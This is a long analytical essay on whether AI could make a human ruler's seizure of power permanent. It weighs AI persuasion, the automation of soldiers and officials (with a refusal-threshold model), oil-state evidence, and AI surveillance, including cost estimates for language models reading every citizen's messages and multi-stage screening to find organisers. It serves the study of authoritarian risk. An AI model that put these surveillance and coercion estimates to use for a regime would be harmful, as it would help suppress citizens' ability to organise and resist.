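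The evidence on personalised propaganda is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a study of 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that the model clearly outperformed human debaters only when it knew details such as its opponent's age and politics. In Hackenburg's much larger study, personalisation made messages less than one point more persuasive on average. A ruler would probably gain more from sending everyone the same persuasive message than from tailoring messages to each citizen's psychology.

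These volunteers all agreed to talk with a chatbot, but most citizens will not give a government's chatbot ten minutes of attention. The other side was also free to answer afterwards. A shift of several points could still save a ruler who would otherwise narrowly lose to a united opposition, but it would not have saved Orbán, who lost by a wide margin despite dominating the media for years.

Control over what people can find out is a greater danger than persuasion. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical scenario in which a few companies' AI systems draft the government's proposals, evaluate them, filter the news and advise citizens on what to think, until hardly anyone can get an unbiased account of who holds power. The persuasion experiments don't measure this danger. People join a protest or an opposition campaign partly because they know that others have seen the same news. When a television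 station reports a bribe, viewers know that their neighbours saw the report too. If each citizen instead asks a private assistant and gets a slightly different answer, a scandal might reach millions of people without any of them expecting the rest to act.

### AI in the hands of the opposition

Journalists and opposition parties can use the same tools. After Venezuela's stolen election, reporters who feared arrest had two AI-generated presenters, "El Pana" and "La Chama", read the news in their place. Before Pakistan's 2024 election, former prime minister Imran Khan campaigned from prison through speeches in an AI clone of his voice, and candidates loyal to him won more seats than any party. AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that a short conversation with a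 model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth for at least two months.

80,000 Hours also acknowledges that competition might keep giving the public better models, and that AI could make government more transparent and make direct democracy easier by combining the preferences of millions of people. If AI let a small newsroom search a million leaked documents in a day, or let a court clear its backlog, each would be a stronger check on a ruler than it is now.

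But Khan stayed in prison and his opponents formed the government, while Maduro was sworn in for another term. AI helped both oppositions to speak, but neither had anyone with the power to enforce the result. This help also depends on access to AI, and a ruler who licenses the AI companies or owns the data centres could leave opponents with weaker models or none, while using AI to watch them.

### How much time there would be

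A gradual takeover usually leaves some institutions working for years. Orbán won three more elections after 2010 before he lost one, and each gave his opponents a chance to learn. The Polish opposition had eight years to do so. Rulers who take over gradually keep elections because winning them brings legitimacy at home and abroad, and they accept some risk of defeat in return. On this record, elections, courts and the press can still remove a ruler in the early years of a gradual takeover, even when he has captured much of the state.

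A sudden seizure backed by force offers no such period. Soldiers took power in Myanmar in 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. Myanmar's generals held no election for almost five years, and observers judged the one they began in December 2025 neither free nor fair. The juntas in Burkina Faso and Niger have postponed elections. In South Korea, parliament stopped a similar attempt within a few hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. That night, 190 members of parliament got into the parliament building, some by climbing the fence, and voted to end martial law while troops were still inside. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later. Parliament could hold the vote only because the soldiers did not use enough force to stop it.

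AI could also make the gradual route faster. 80,000 Hours warns that elections may come too slowly to have much influence if technology changes the country between votes. If recovery typically takes one electoral term, a government that could automate its police and civil service within two or three years would finish before most oppositions had a chance to win power back. It could keep holding elections and counting the votes honestly, and cancel only the one it expected to lose. Its opponents would then have to recognise the danger when the government signed the contracts for this automation, while the courts were still sitting and newspapers were still free to report it.

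## Could a ruler do without human soldiers, officials and workers?

Rulers, like courts, depend on other people to carry out their orders. If soldiers, officials and workers can bring down a government by refusing to serve it, a government that needs none of them no longer has the weakness that ended most past dictatorships. Most of the argument for irreversibility depends on this premise.

### Why rulers need obedience

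La Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552, argues that a tyrant is kept in power by the five or six people he listens to, rather than by guards and weapons. Six hundred more people profit under those few, and the six hundred give six thousand others posts in the provinces and the treasury, until millions of people have some stake in the tyranny. La Boétie also argues that the people closest to a tyrant are the most dangerous to him, observing that Roman emperors' own guards had killed more emperors than they had saved.

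Two centuries later, David Hume gave a reason for this dependence in *Of the First Principles of Government*. The governed always outnumber their governors, so rulers have nothing to support them except opinion, meaning people's belief that the government is useful or has a right to rule. Hume conceded that an Egyptian sultan could drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but said he had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who guarded him, "like men, by their opinion". So a despot could already ignore what most people thought, and obedient machines would let him ignore what his guards thought too. He would still need the loyalty of whoever maintained and instructed the machines.

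The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a theory of resistance. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills, habits of obedience, material resources and the ability to punish. People supply all six, so they can withdraw them. But Sharp says disobedience thwarts a ruler only in proportion to how many people and institutions disobey and how much the ruler depends on them. By this reasoning, if a ruler no longer depended on some group, that group's refusal would no longer hurt him.

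Ralph Summy discussed this case in a chapter of *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence*, before anyone proposed that AI might create it. He argues that a ruler can be as ruthless towards people from whom he needs nothing as towards people he considers subhuman. Such people have to find a third party on whom the ruler does depend. Black people in the American South had little leverage over the white authorities there, but they won over Northern voters, who had leverage over the national government. Summy also describes a strike by prisoners at the Soviet labour camp of Vorkuta in 1953. Russian guards sympathised with the strikers and smuggled in supplies, until the authorities replaced them with soldiers from distant republics who spoke no Russian. This had much the same effect as automating the guards would, and the strike eventually collapsed.

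### The danger of relying on an army

Rulers have a good reason to want machines in place of soldiers. Svolik (2012) points out in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and secret services handle everyday repression, but only the army has the numbers to stop tens of thousands of protesters. Yet the weapons and privileges that enable soldiers to defeat the public also enable them to overthrow the ruler. Economists call it moral hazard when one party relies on another whose interests differ and whose conduct it can't fully control.

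A dictator can keep the army weak, as Tunisia's presidents did for decades. But when protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff refused to help, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled. A dictator who gives the army a large role at home also gives it power over him. By the 1930s, Cuba's government could not keep order without soldiers. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill in 1936 that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him. Between these extremes, Svolik finds, rulers and generals bargain by threatening each other, and sometimes one side misjudges and a coup follows.

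Secret police create a similar problem. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2019) models agencies whose job is to stop opponents from organising, and shows how their agents can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

AI might free rulers from this dilemma, because a force of loyal machines could suppress an uprising without giving any general the power to stage a coup. But people would still have to write the software, hold the access codes and repair the equipment. If they could disable or redirect the force, they would be in the position Batista held, and there would be far fewer of them to persuade or bribe. The generals would also see the change coming. An army that can still remove the ruler has good reason to block a programme that would make it unnecessary, or to act before it is complete.

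### When enforcers refused

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied more than a hundred campaigns of civil resistance between 1900 and 2006. They estimated that nonviolent revolutionary movements were 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, according to the sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad (2012). Defections had no measurable effect on the outcome of armed struggles.

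The figure of 46 almost certainly compares odds rather than probabilities, since about half of the nonviolent campaigns in their data succeeded, and multiplying any probability above roughly 2 per cent by 46 gives more than 100 per cent. If a campaign had one chance in three without defections, which is odds of 1 to 2, then odds 46 times better would be 23 to 1, or a 96 per cent chance. That is still a very large effect, but part of the link probably arises because soldiers are quicker to desert a ruler who already looks finished. Chenoweth has also voiced doubts about what defection achieves, questioning in the essay *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (Dawson College, 2017) whether crowds in Egypt really made one part of the regime turn against the other.

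In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) study forty "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014, in which an army had to choose whether to shoot at protesters. Each was a nonviolent mass protest that drew at least a thousand people, demanded a change of regime or of basic institutions, and met with at least medium-scale government repression. They conclude that the army is "the ultimate arbiter of regime survival" in such protests. Their selection favours that conclusion, because it leaves out protests in which the government gave way before using much force. They find that whether an army shoots depends largely on the type of regime and on the army's own record of human rights abuses. In *The "dictator's endgame"*, which compares Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989, they add that commanders defend a dictator when their own safety and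 income depend on his staying in office.

East Germany shows how refusal can work without a mutiny. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some of the militiamen had not turned up, and three local party secretaries had signed a public appeal for calm. The acting district party chief asked Berlin what to do, got no decision in time, and pulled his forces back. Within ten days the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had removed the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone* (2022) that mass disobedience threatens leaders because it makes the country harder to govern and encourages the people around them to abandon them.

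Some militiamen in Leipzig did not turn up. An automated force would not have had that problem, and it might not have needed a district official to give the order to fire on the crowd. But the leaders in Berlin had also failed to give that order. A ruler who fears the consequences may not order machines to fire, even if they would carry out the order.

Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded South Korea's special forces, testified that President Yoon telephoned him in December 2024 and ordered him to break down the doors of parliament and bring out the members. Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he too was ordered to remove members, and that he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who blocked the troops, and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police, with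 making the vote against martial law possible. The decisive refusals came from a few officers over a few hours. This is the strongest recent evidence for the premise, because machines that obeyed the president might well have cleared the chamber before the vote.

### When enforcers stayed loyal

Belarus had larger crowds than Leipzig, but its ruler stayed in power. After Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80 per cent of the vote in August 2020, hundreds of thousands of people marched in Minsk and other cities. Some police officers resigned, but most stayed, and they detained more than 30,000 people over the following months. When staff at state television walked out, Russian broadcasters sent replacements. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said he had a police reserve ready to send, but Lukashenko never needed it.

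China's leaders survived a senior commander's refusal in May 1989, when Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers led the troops into the city, and a court martial later sent Xu to prison. Arab rulers have used recruitment and foreign help to make refusal less likely. In Syria, the Assads filled key security posts with members of their own Alawi minority. Svolik argues that these Alawis feared they would all fall with the regime. In Bahrain, 1,200 soldiers from Saudi Arabia saved the monarchy in 2011.

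Rulers can therefore already reduce their dependence on any particular group of people, and AI would extend methods that have worked without it. But these cases also weaken the claim that human refusal is a reliable safeguard today. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* finds that protest campaigns can bring down regimes, but usually only if the military permits it. The regimes that follow tend to be more democratic when the military was less involved.

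### How much automation would make refusal harmless?

A ruler would not have to replace everyone. Take as full coercive capacity all the force he could use if every soldier and police officer obeyed and every machine worked. Suppose that suppressing an uprising needs 40 per cent of this, and that 80 per cent of the human enforcers refuse. If machines supply a share *a* of full capacity and all keep working, the ruler is left with

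*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.2.

If four in five enforcers refuse and none of the work is automated, the ruler keeps 20 per cent of his enforcement capacity, which is less than the 40 per cent he needs. Each additional 10 points of automation raises what he keeps by 8 points, so he reaches 40 per cent when *a*, the automated share, is 25 per cent. Beyond that point, the same rate of refusal no longer stops him.

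The result depends heavily on the assumption that the machines keep working. Drones need charged batteries, spare parts and people to repair them. The data centres that run their software need electricity, cooling and technicians, and any of those technicians might join the refusal. If half of the automated capacity failed when its support staff walked out, the threshold would rise from 25 to 67 per cent.

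| Human enforcers who refuse | Automation needed if all machines keep working | Automation needed if half keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | None |
| 80% | 25% | 67% |
| 90% | 33% | 75% |
| 100% | 40% | 80% |

The top row explains cases such as Belarus. When suppression needs only 40 per cent of capacity, a ruler with no machines can stay in power even if up to 60 per cent of his forces refuse orders.

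An automated force is likely to be better at stopping a sudden uprising than at governing a hostile country year after year. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government collapsed within a week of the first protests, and a fleet of drones might operate that long without much maintenance. A campaign lasting months would put far more strain on its support staff.

The model also uses a fixed refusal rate, although soldiers decide partly by guessing who will win. If machines supplied only 10 per cent of capacity, the ruler would need a third of his human enforcers to obey. Some who would otherwise have refused might obey because they expected the machines to prevail, so automation could matter well below the 25 per cent threshold. But suppression could be harder than the model implies if enforcers who refuse fight for the opposition, or if the opposition buys drones too. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar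 al-Assad in 2024 used drones against his army. The machines might also refuse if developers had trained them to reject unlawful orders.

Finally, the term "coercive capacity" covers very different kinds of work. A drone can watch a crowd or kill people in it, but it cannot search a house, take someone into custody or guard a prison. Lukashenko's police defeated the protests mainly by arresting people. A ruler whose machines could only kill would have to choose between doing nothing and committing a massacre, which might turn his remaining supporters and foreign partners against him.

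### How far automation has come

As of late 2026, no state is close to replacing its soldiers with machines. Drones cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, but people choose most of the targets and steer most of the aircraft. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said in July 2025 that it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only drones and ground robots, which soldiers operated from a distance. Ground robots otherwise mostly carry supplies and bring back the wounded. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts, but not widely.

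The United States plans to expand its use of such weapons quickly. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Under the memo, the project's staff must also direct the armed services to set up career fields for robotics, so the plan still assumes many human operators. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

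The command is meant for war abroad, and nothing in the memo suggests that its machines would be loyal to one person. It is relevant to coups because fewer officers could refuse an order if a single headquarters directed a large unmanned force than if several separate services did. The risk therefore depends largely on how many people must approve an order to use that force, and on whether any of them answers to someone other than the president.

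International law is unlikely to slow this down soon. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to work out a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported. The talks proceed by consensus, so any country can block a result. Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. In any case, the talks concern weapons in armed conflict, and even a treaty that required human control over each strike would let a ruler pick a few loyal people to exercise that control.

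Automation has mainly helped police observe. Many American police departments send drones to emergency calls before officers arrive, and cameras read licence plates automatically. Machines that use force are rare. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive attached to a bomb-disposal robot, but an officer controlled the robot. Arrests still require people. The United States has more than 700,000 police officers, while manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, few of which could have done an officer's job.

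Office work is easier to automate, and officials do more of a regime's coercion than the word "enforcer" suggests. *Functionaries of Repression* (Ritter and Tertytchnaya, 2025) describes how local politicians, programme officers and ministry staff repress people without violence by applying rules and benefits unequally. Software can already refuse a permit or stop a payment, but it still needs somebody to run it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement, saying it would make tenders free of corruption. Three months later, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

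### Strikes and taxes

Workers can hurt a ruler by stopping production or withholding taxes. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so a US government that lost the cooperation of most workers would soon be in financial trouble. Forethought argues that AI could end this dependence, because a ruler could replace strikers with AI workers. Its report cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to operate in 2025, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. At that price, a robot would cost a ruler less than most manual workers do, if it were good enough to do their work.

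Workers would lose the power to strike more slowly than they lost jobs. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers, a tiny part of the labour force, cut production so far that the Shah lost most of his export income. If AI came to produce most of a country's wealth, the people who ran its power stations, chip supply and data centres could have similar leverage. As automation spread, fewer people would hold this leverage, and it would end only when machines could also build and repair the machines. A small group is easier for a ruler to pay well or to threaten, but each of its members is harder to replace.

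### Oil wealth as a test

Some governments already rely largely on income that few of their citizens help to produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that states that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, which reduces people's demands for a say, and can also pay for larger security forces.

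Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot isolate the effect of oil, since the two countries differ in many other ways. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their oil and mineral income rose.

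Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a turning point. Until the 1970s foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poor countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. This fits the theory well, since oil income can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if he receives it. However, the evidence comes from a few decades and a limited number of oil states.

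The most relevant result for irreversibility comes from *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), in which Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared each dictatorship with itself as its oil income changed. More oil income helped regimes survive, mainly by making it less likely that a rival autocratic group would replace them. It was also associated with higher military spending, which may have deterred coups. This evidence suggests that oil money helps a ruler most against insiders, who have removed most dictators.

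Oil is an imperfect test because it frees a ruler from taxpayers but leaves him dependent on soldiers and officials. After the uprisings of early 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on wages, housing and other benefits. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he still had reason to fear their anger. AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so the oil studies may understate its effect.

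In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison, arguing that governments and companies educate people and look after them partly because they need productive workers and taxpayers. If AI supplied the income instead, that incentive would fade, and ordinary people would lose bargaining power even without a coup. Norway is a counterexample among the oil states. It was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. New income that needs few workers seems less dangerous where voters already control the government that receives it. A ruler who seized power first and automated the economy afterwards would face no such control.

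### Full, partial and selective replacement

A ruler could do without human soldiers, officials and workers entirely only if machines could fight, make arrests, run ministries, generate power and repair one another without human help. AI has advanced fastest in software and office work, but robots are still too few and too limited for the physical work. Full replacement is therefore unlikely before the late 2030s, even in a rich country, though rapid progress in robot manufacturing could bring that date forward.

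Partial replacement could come much sooner. A state that built many autonomous weapons and automated much of its administration might pass a threshold like the 25 per cent in the example in the early 2030s. Its ruler could then survive refusals that would have brought down an earlier government. He would still depend on technicians, suppliers and some police, and a long strike or a split among them could remove him.

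The nearest danger is that a ruler automates only a few critical units. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. The events in Seoul depended on a few hundred soldiers, and an advanced military could plausibly automate a force of that size within several years. Such a force could decide whether a seizure succeeded, but it could not collect taxes, staff hospitals or police a country of fifty million people the following week. So the new ruler would still need most of the people who could bring him down.

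## Could surveillance stop all organised resistance?

The technicians, suppliers and police whom a new ruler still needed could bring him down only by acting together. If one engineer walks out of a data centre, the ruler can replace her, but if several hundred leave on the same day, the machines may stop. Somebody has to organise a walkout like that, and surveillance could protect the ruler by finding those people before others join them.

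To stop all organised resistance through surveillance, a government has to collect information about people, interpret it, identify the organisers, and act before they succeed. A failure at any stage can let a movement grow. Collecting more information is of little use if nobody reads it, and even a perfect list of opponents won't stop them if the leaders can't decide what to do.

### What held the Stasi back

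East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1989, according to *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012). The country had 16.4 million people, so there was one employee for every 180 citizens, compared with one for every 595 for the Soviet KGB. Counting informers, about one person in 59 worked for the Stasi. Its central card file covered six million people, including a million West Germans, though many people were listed only because of a routine security check.

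Even so, the Stasi saw only a sample of what people wrote and said. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (Popplewell, 1992) notes that in Erfurt it opened about 3,000 of the 90,000 letters posted each day. It also collected more than it could use. *»Big Data« als Vision* (Bergien, 2017) describes how security services in both German states felt overwhelmed by a "flood of information" in the 1960s, when a Stasi background check took four to five weeks. By the late 1980s, computers had cut this to a few days, and the records department answered 14.6 million queries in 1988, up from 2.2 million in 1968. But district offices still sent their queries by courier. The Stasi also built a database to show officers links between cases that they hadn't thought to look for, but few people had access to it, and staff often failed to enter what they knew.

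Interpretation was therefore the main bottleneck, and even 91,000 people were too few for it.

The Stasi was much better at identifying organised opponents. Its report of 1 June 1989 counted 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members (*Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, in German History in Documents and Images). The branch responsible for them had almost 1,500 full-time staff, or more than one for every two members, according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek. Yet the opposition became a mass movement within a few weeks that autumn, according to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive. Almost all of the 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig on 9 October must have come from outside the groups the Stasi had counted. Knowing who the organisers were did not let East Germany's leaders predict how many others would follow, or make them willing to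 open fire.

### The cost of reading everything

By the time Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, collecting data had become cheap. According to Amnesty International, the US National Security Agency could apparently gather 5 billion mobile-phone location records a day and 42 billion internet records a month. *The Stasi and the HV A* (Spiekermann, 2014) reports that Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, said this would have been "a dream come true" for his old service. But analysts could read only a tiny part of the data.

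Language models have removed much of that limit. They process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a government wants a model to read 10,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million people, or roughly 7,500 words of messages, posts and transcribed calls per person. That comes to one trillion tokens a day. In 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for text input to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, the reading would cost $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

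A person takes about half an hour to read 7,500 words, so one reader could cover sixteen citizens in an eight-hour day. Reading that much from every East German each day would have taken about a million people, eleven times the Stasi's full-time staff. A model could do it for about $6 million a year at the illustrative price.

The estimate leaves out storage, transcription, video and the model's written reports, and a cheap model would miss more than a better one. But even at a hundred times the price, surveillance of 100 million people would cost $3.65 billion a year. China, with fourteen times as many people, reports spending more than a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) a year on public security. Prices are also likely to keep falling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year.

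Cost would therefore no longer stop a government from reading everything people write. This is probably the largest change AI has made to surveillance so far, and it requires no robots or further advances in AI.

### A million false alarms

Reading everyone's messages does not reliably identify who is dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million people are organising resistance, and that a model correctly flags 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about a million other people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be an organiser. If the false-alarm rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.01 per cent, the model would still wrongly flag about 10,000 people, and organisers would make up 9 per cent of those flagged.

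A secret police force that had to investigate a million suspects by hand would be no better off than before. But AI can also investigate the suspects. A second model could read everything each suspect had written in the past year, which would take about 3.65 trillion tokens in total, or $365,000 at the same price. If each further check was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, the number of false alarms would fall quickly.

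| Screening | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 1% false alarms | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| One check, 0.01% false alarms | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Two independent checks, 1% each | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Three independent checks, 1% each | 970 | 100 | 91% |

Real checks would not be independent. The secretary of a football supporters' club, for example, arranges meetings, collects money and complains about the police, so she may look like an organiser every time a model reads her messages. If 10,000 people were like her, repeating the check would never raise the share of organisers among those flagged above about 9 per cent. Only different evidence, such as a search of her home or an informer in the club, could clear her. Each additional check would also wrongly clear a few real organisers.

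A ruler may not care about punishing the innocent. *From Democracies to Autocracies* includes the case of China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data on the residents of Xinjiang and flags people for the police to investigate. According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained 706 others as criminals. A government prepared to do this can use an inaccurate test. But it also removes workers it may need, and people who see their law-abiding neighbours disappear have less reason to think that obedience will keep them safe.

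The same test works much better for a ruler who watches his own officials. If ten of his 1,000 most senior officers are plotting a coup, a 99 per cent accurate test flags about twenty people, and half of them are plotters. Since insiders have removed most dictators, a system too inaccurate to police a whole country might still protect a ruler from his most dangerous opponents.

### Evidence from China

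The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest predates the spread of language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies. The purchase records came from a database of nearly three million government contracts.

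Security agencies bought more of this technology after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a large city. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. The police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem to cause protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people turn out but which the police can't control. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, they predicted where else it would break out from local conditions such as thunder and rain. They then compared how strongly the weather affected unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition and in places that had bought little.

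A one-standard-deviation increase in a prefecture's stock of the technology reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone had no effect, which suggests that interpreting the pictures mattered more than collecting them. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-security bodies made no difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

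This is good evidence that AI can make local protests less common, but the effect is far from stopping all resistance. The estimate is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Most of the events were small, and none came close to threatening the government. Beraja and colleagues caution against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

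In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they joined the Golden Shield, a national police database and surveillance project. After joining, local governments arrested more activists and spent more on security but less on public services. This suggests that a government has less need to keep everyone else content if it can identify its opponents.

It is less certain whether digital repression keeps regimes in power. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright examined 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year. Between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average. Rich and well-organised states can afford better surveillance and are also harder to overthrow, so the comparison may overstate the effect of digital repression. Governments that increased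 digital repression also tended to torture and kill more opponents. They seem to have used surveillance to choose whom to attack, rather than as a substitute for force.

### Language models as censors and analysts

Governments have begun to use language models for the same work. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese data set of 133,000 texts, built to help a language model recognise politically sensitive material. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. One used an old saying about followers who desert a fallen leader, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". A language model can detect the political meaning of that remark, which a filter for banned words would miss.

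A month earlier, in a case it named "Peer Review", OpenAI had closed accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests against China in Western countries. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), which examines whether language models will help people design surveillance systems, discusses the case alongside Oculus, a system that Russia's internet regulator uses to search images and video for banned content. The Peer Review tool appeared to run on other models, including one from Meta whose weights anyone could download, so closing the accounts would not have disabled it.

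These cases show that governments and their contractors want such systems, but not how much resistance the systems prevent. *AI-tocracy* measured this for facial recognition, but no study has yet done so for language models. Its estimate that facial recognition removed a quarter to a half of the weather's effect on protests probably understates what current AI could do, since police can use facial recognition to learn who was in a square but not what they were planning.

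### Protests under surveillance

In November 2022 China had one of the world's most extensive camera networks, and its Covid rules required people to scan a health code on their phones to enter many buildings. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed at least ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. Within three days crowds had gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, many holding blank sheets of paper. In Shanghai some called for Xi Jinping to step down.

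The police later identified many of the protesters, partly from phone data, and detained some weeks after the protests. By then the government had dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The surveillance system had worked too slowly to prevent the protests, and it had little to detect in advance because many of the protesters had planned nothing before the fire.

Faster AI might shorten the delay. A system that tracked phone locations and messages in real time could alert the police when the first fifty people were on their way to a square. It could not identify organisers before anyone had begun to organise, but it might keep a spontaneous crowd small. The Chinese protests also ended without endangering the regime. They are evidence that people under heavy surveillance can still win a change of policy, which is much easier than removing a ruler.

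Iran's government had more trouble acting on what it knew. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022, protests continued for months. The security forces killed hundreds of people and arrested thousands. The state then used cameras, drones and a reporting app to identify women who appeared in public without a headscarf, sent warnings to drivers and impounded cars. Many women still went without one, and in December 2024 the government put a harsher headscarf law on hold. It could identify the women, but there were too many to punish without risking another revolt.

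AI could make some punishments easier to impose by automatically fining people, blocking their bank cards or cancelling their travel, without the ruler having to arrest them. But shutting millions of people out of banking and travel would harm the ruler for as long as he needed their work.

### What people hide from the state

The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone because people in Eastern Europe had hidden what they thought, which he calls preference falsification. Someone who hates the government may still praise it in public until enough others are protesting to make it safe to join, and the number required varies from person to person.

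In a hypothetical power company with 1,000 workers, one worker will strike alone, another will strike once she sees one striker, another once he sees two, and so on, until the whole company has stopped. If the second worker instead needs to see two strikers before she will join, the first worker strikes alone, nobody follows, and he loses his job. The two workforces are almost equally discontented, and nobody could tell them apart with an opinion survey, but only a strike by the original workforce would black out the capital.

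A ruler who could read his subjects' private messages would learn more about them than from their public statements. He still might not be able to predict a strike, because people often don't know what they would do until they see a crowd. Better AI could reduce this uncertainty by comparing what people say with what they have done in similar situations. It could also make prediction less important, if it spotted the first striker within minutes and kept the news from reaching anyone else.

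Fear also damages the data a government's AI learns from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang describes a "digital dictator's dilemma", in which people reveal less as repression increases, so the government's AI can learn less from what they write. Using data on Chinese censorship, he found that AI trained on more heavily censored material was less accurate at censoring. Accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they thought. Adding more data of the same kind did little to improve accuracy, but adding data from outside the censored environment helped.

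That last result is bad news for a country that had been free until the seizure. Its new ruler would inherit years of frank emails, posts and conversations with chatbots, and could train a model on them to recognise how discontented people write when they are not afraid. The material would become less useful as people grew more careful and political issues changed, but it would help him most in the first years, when a new regime is usually in the greatest danger.

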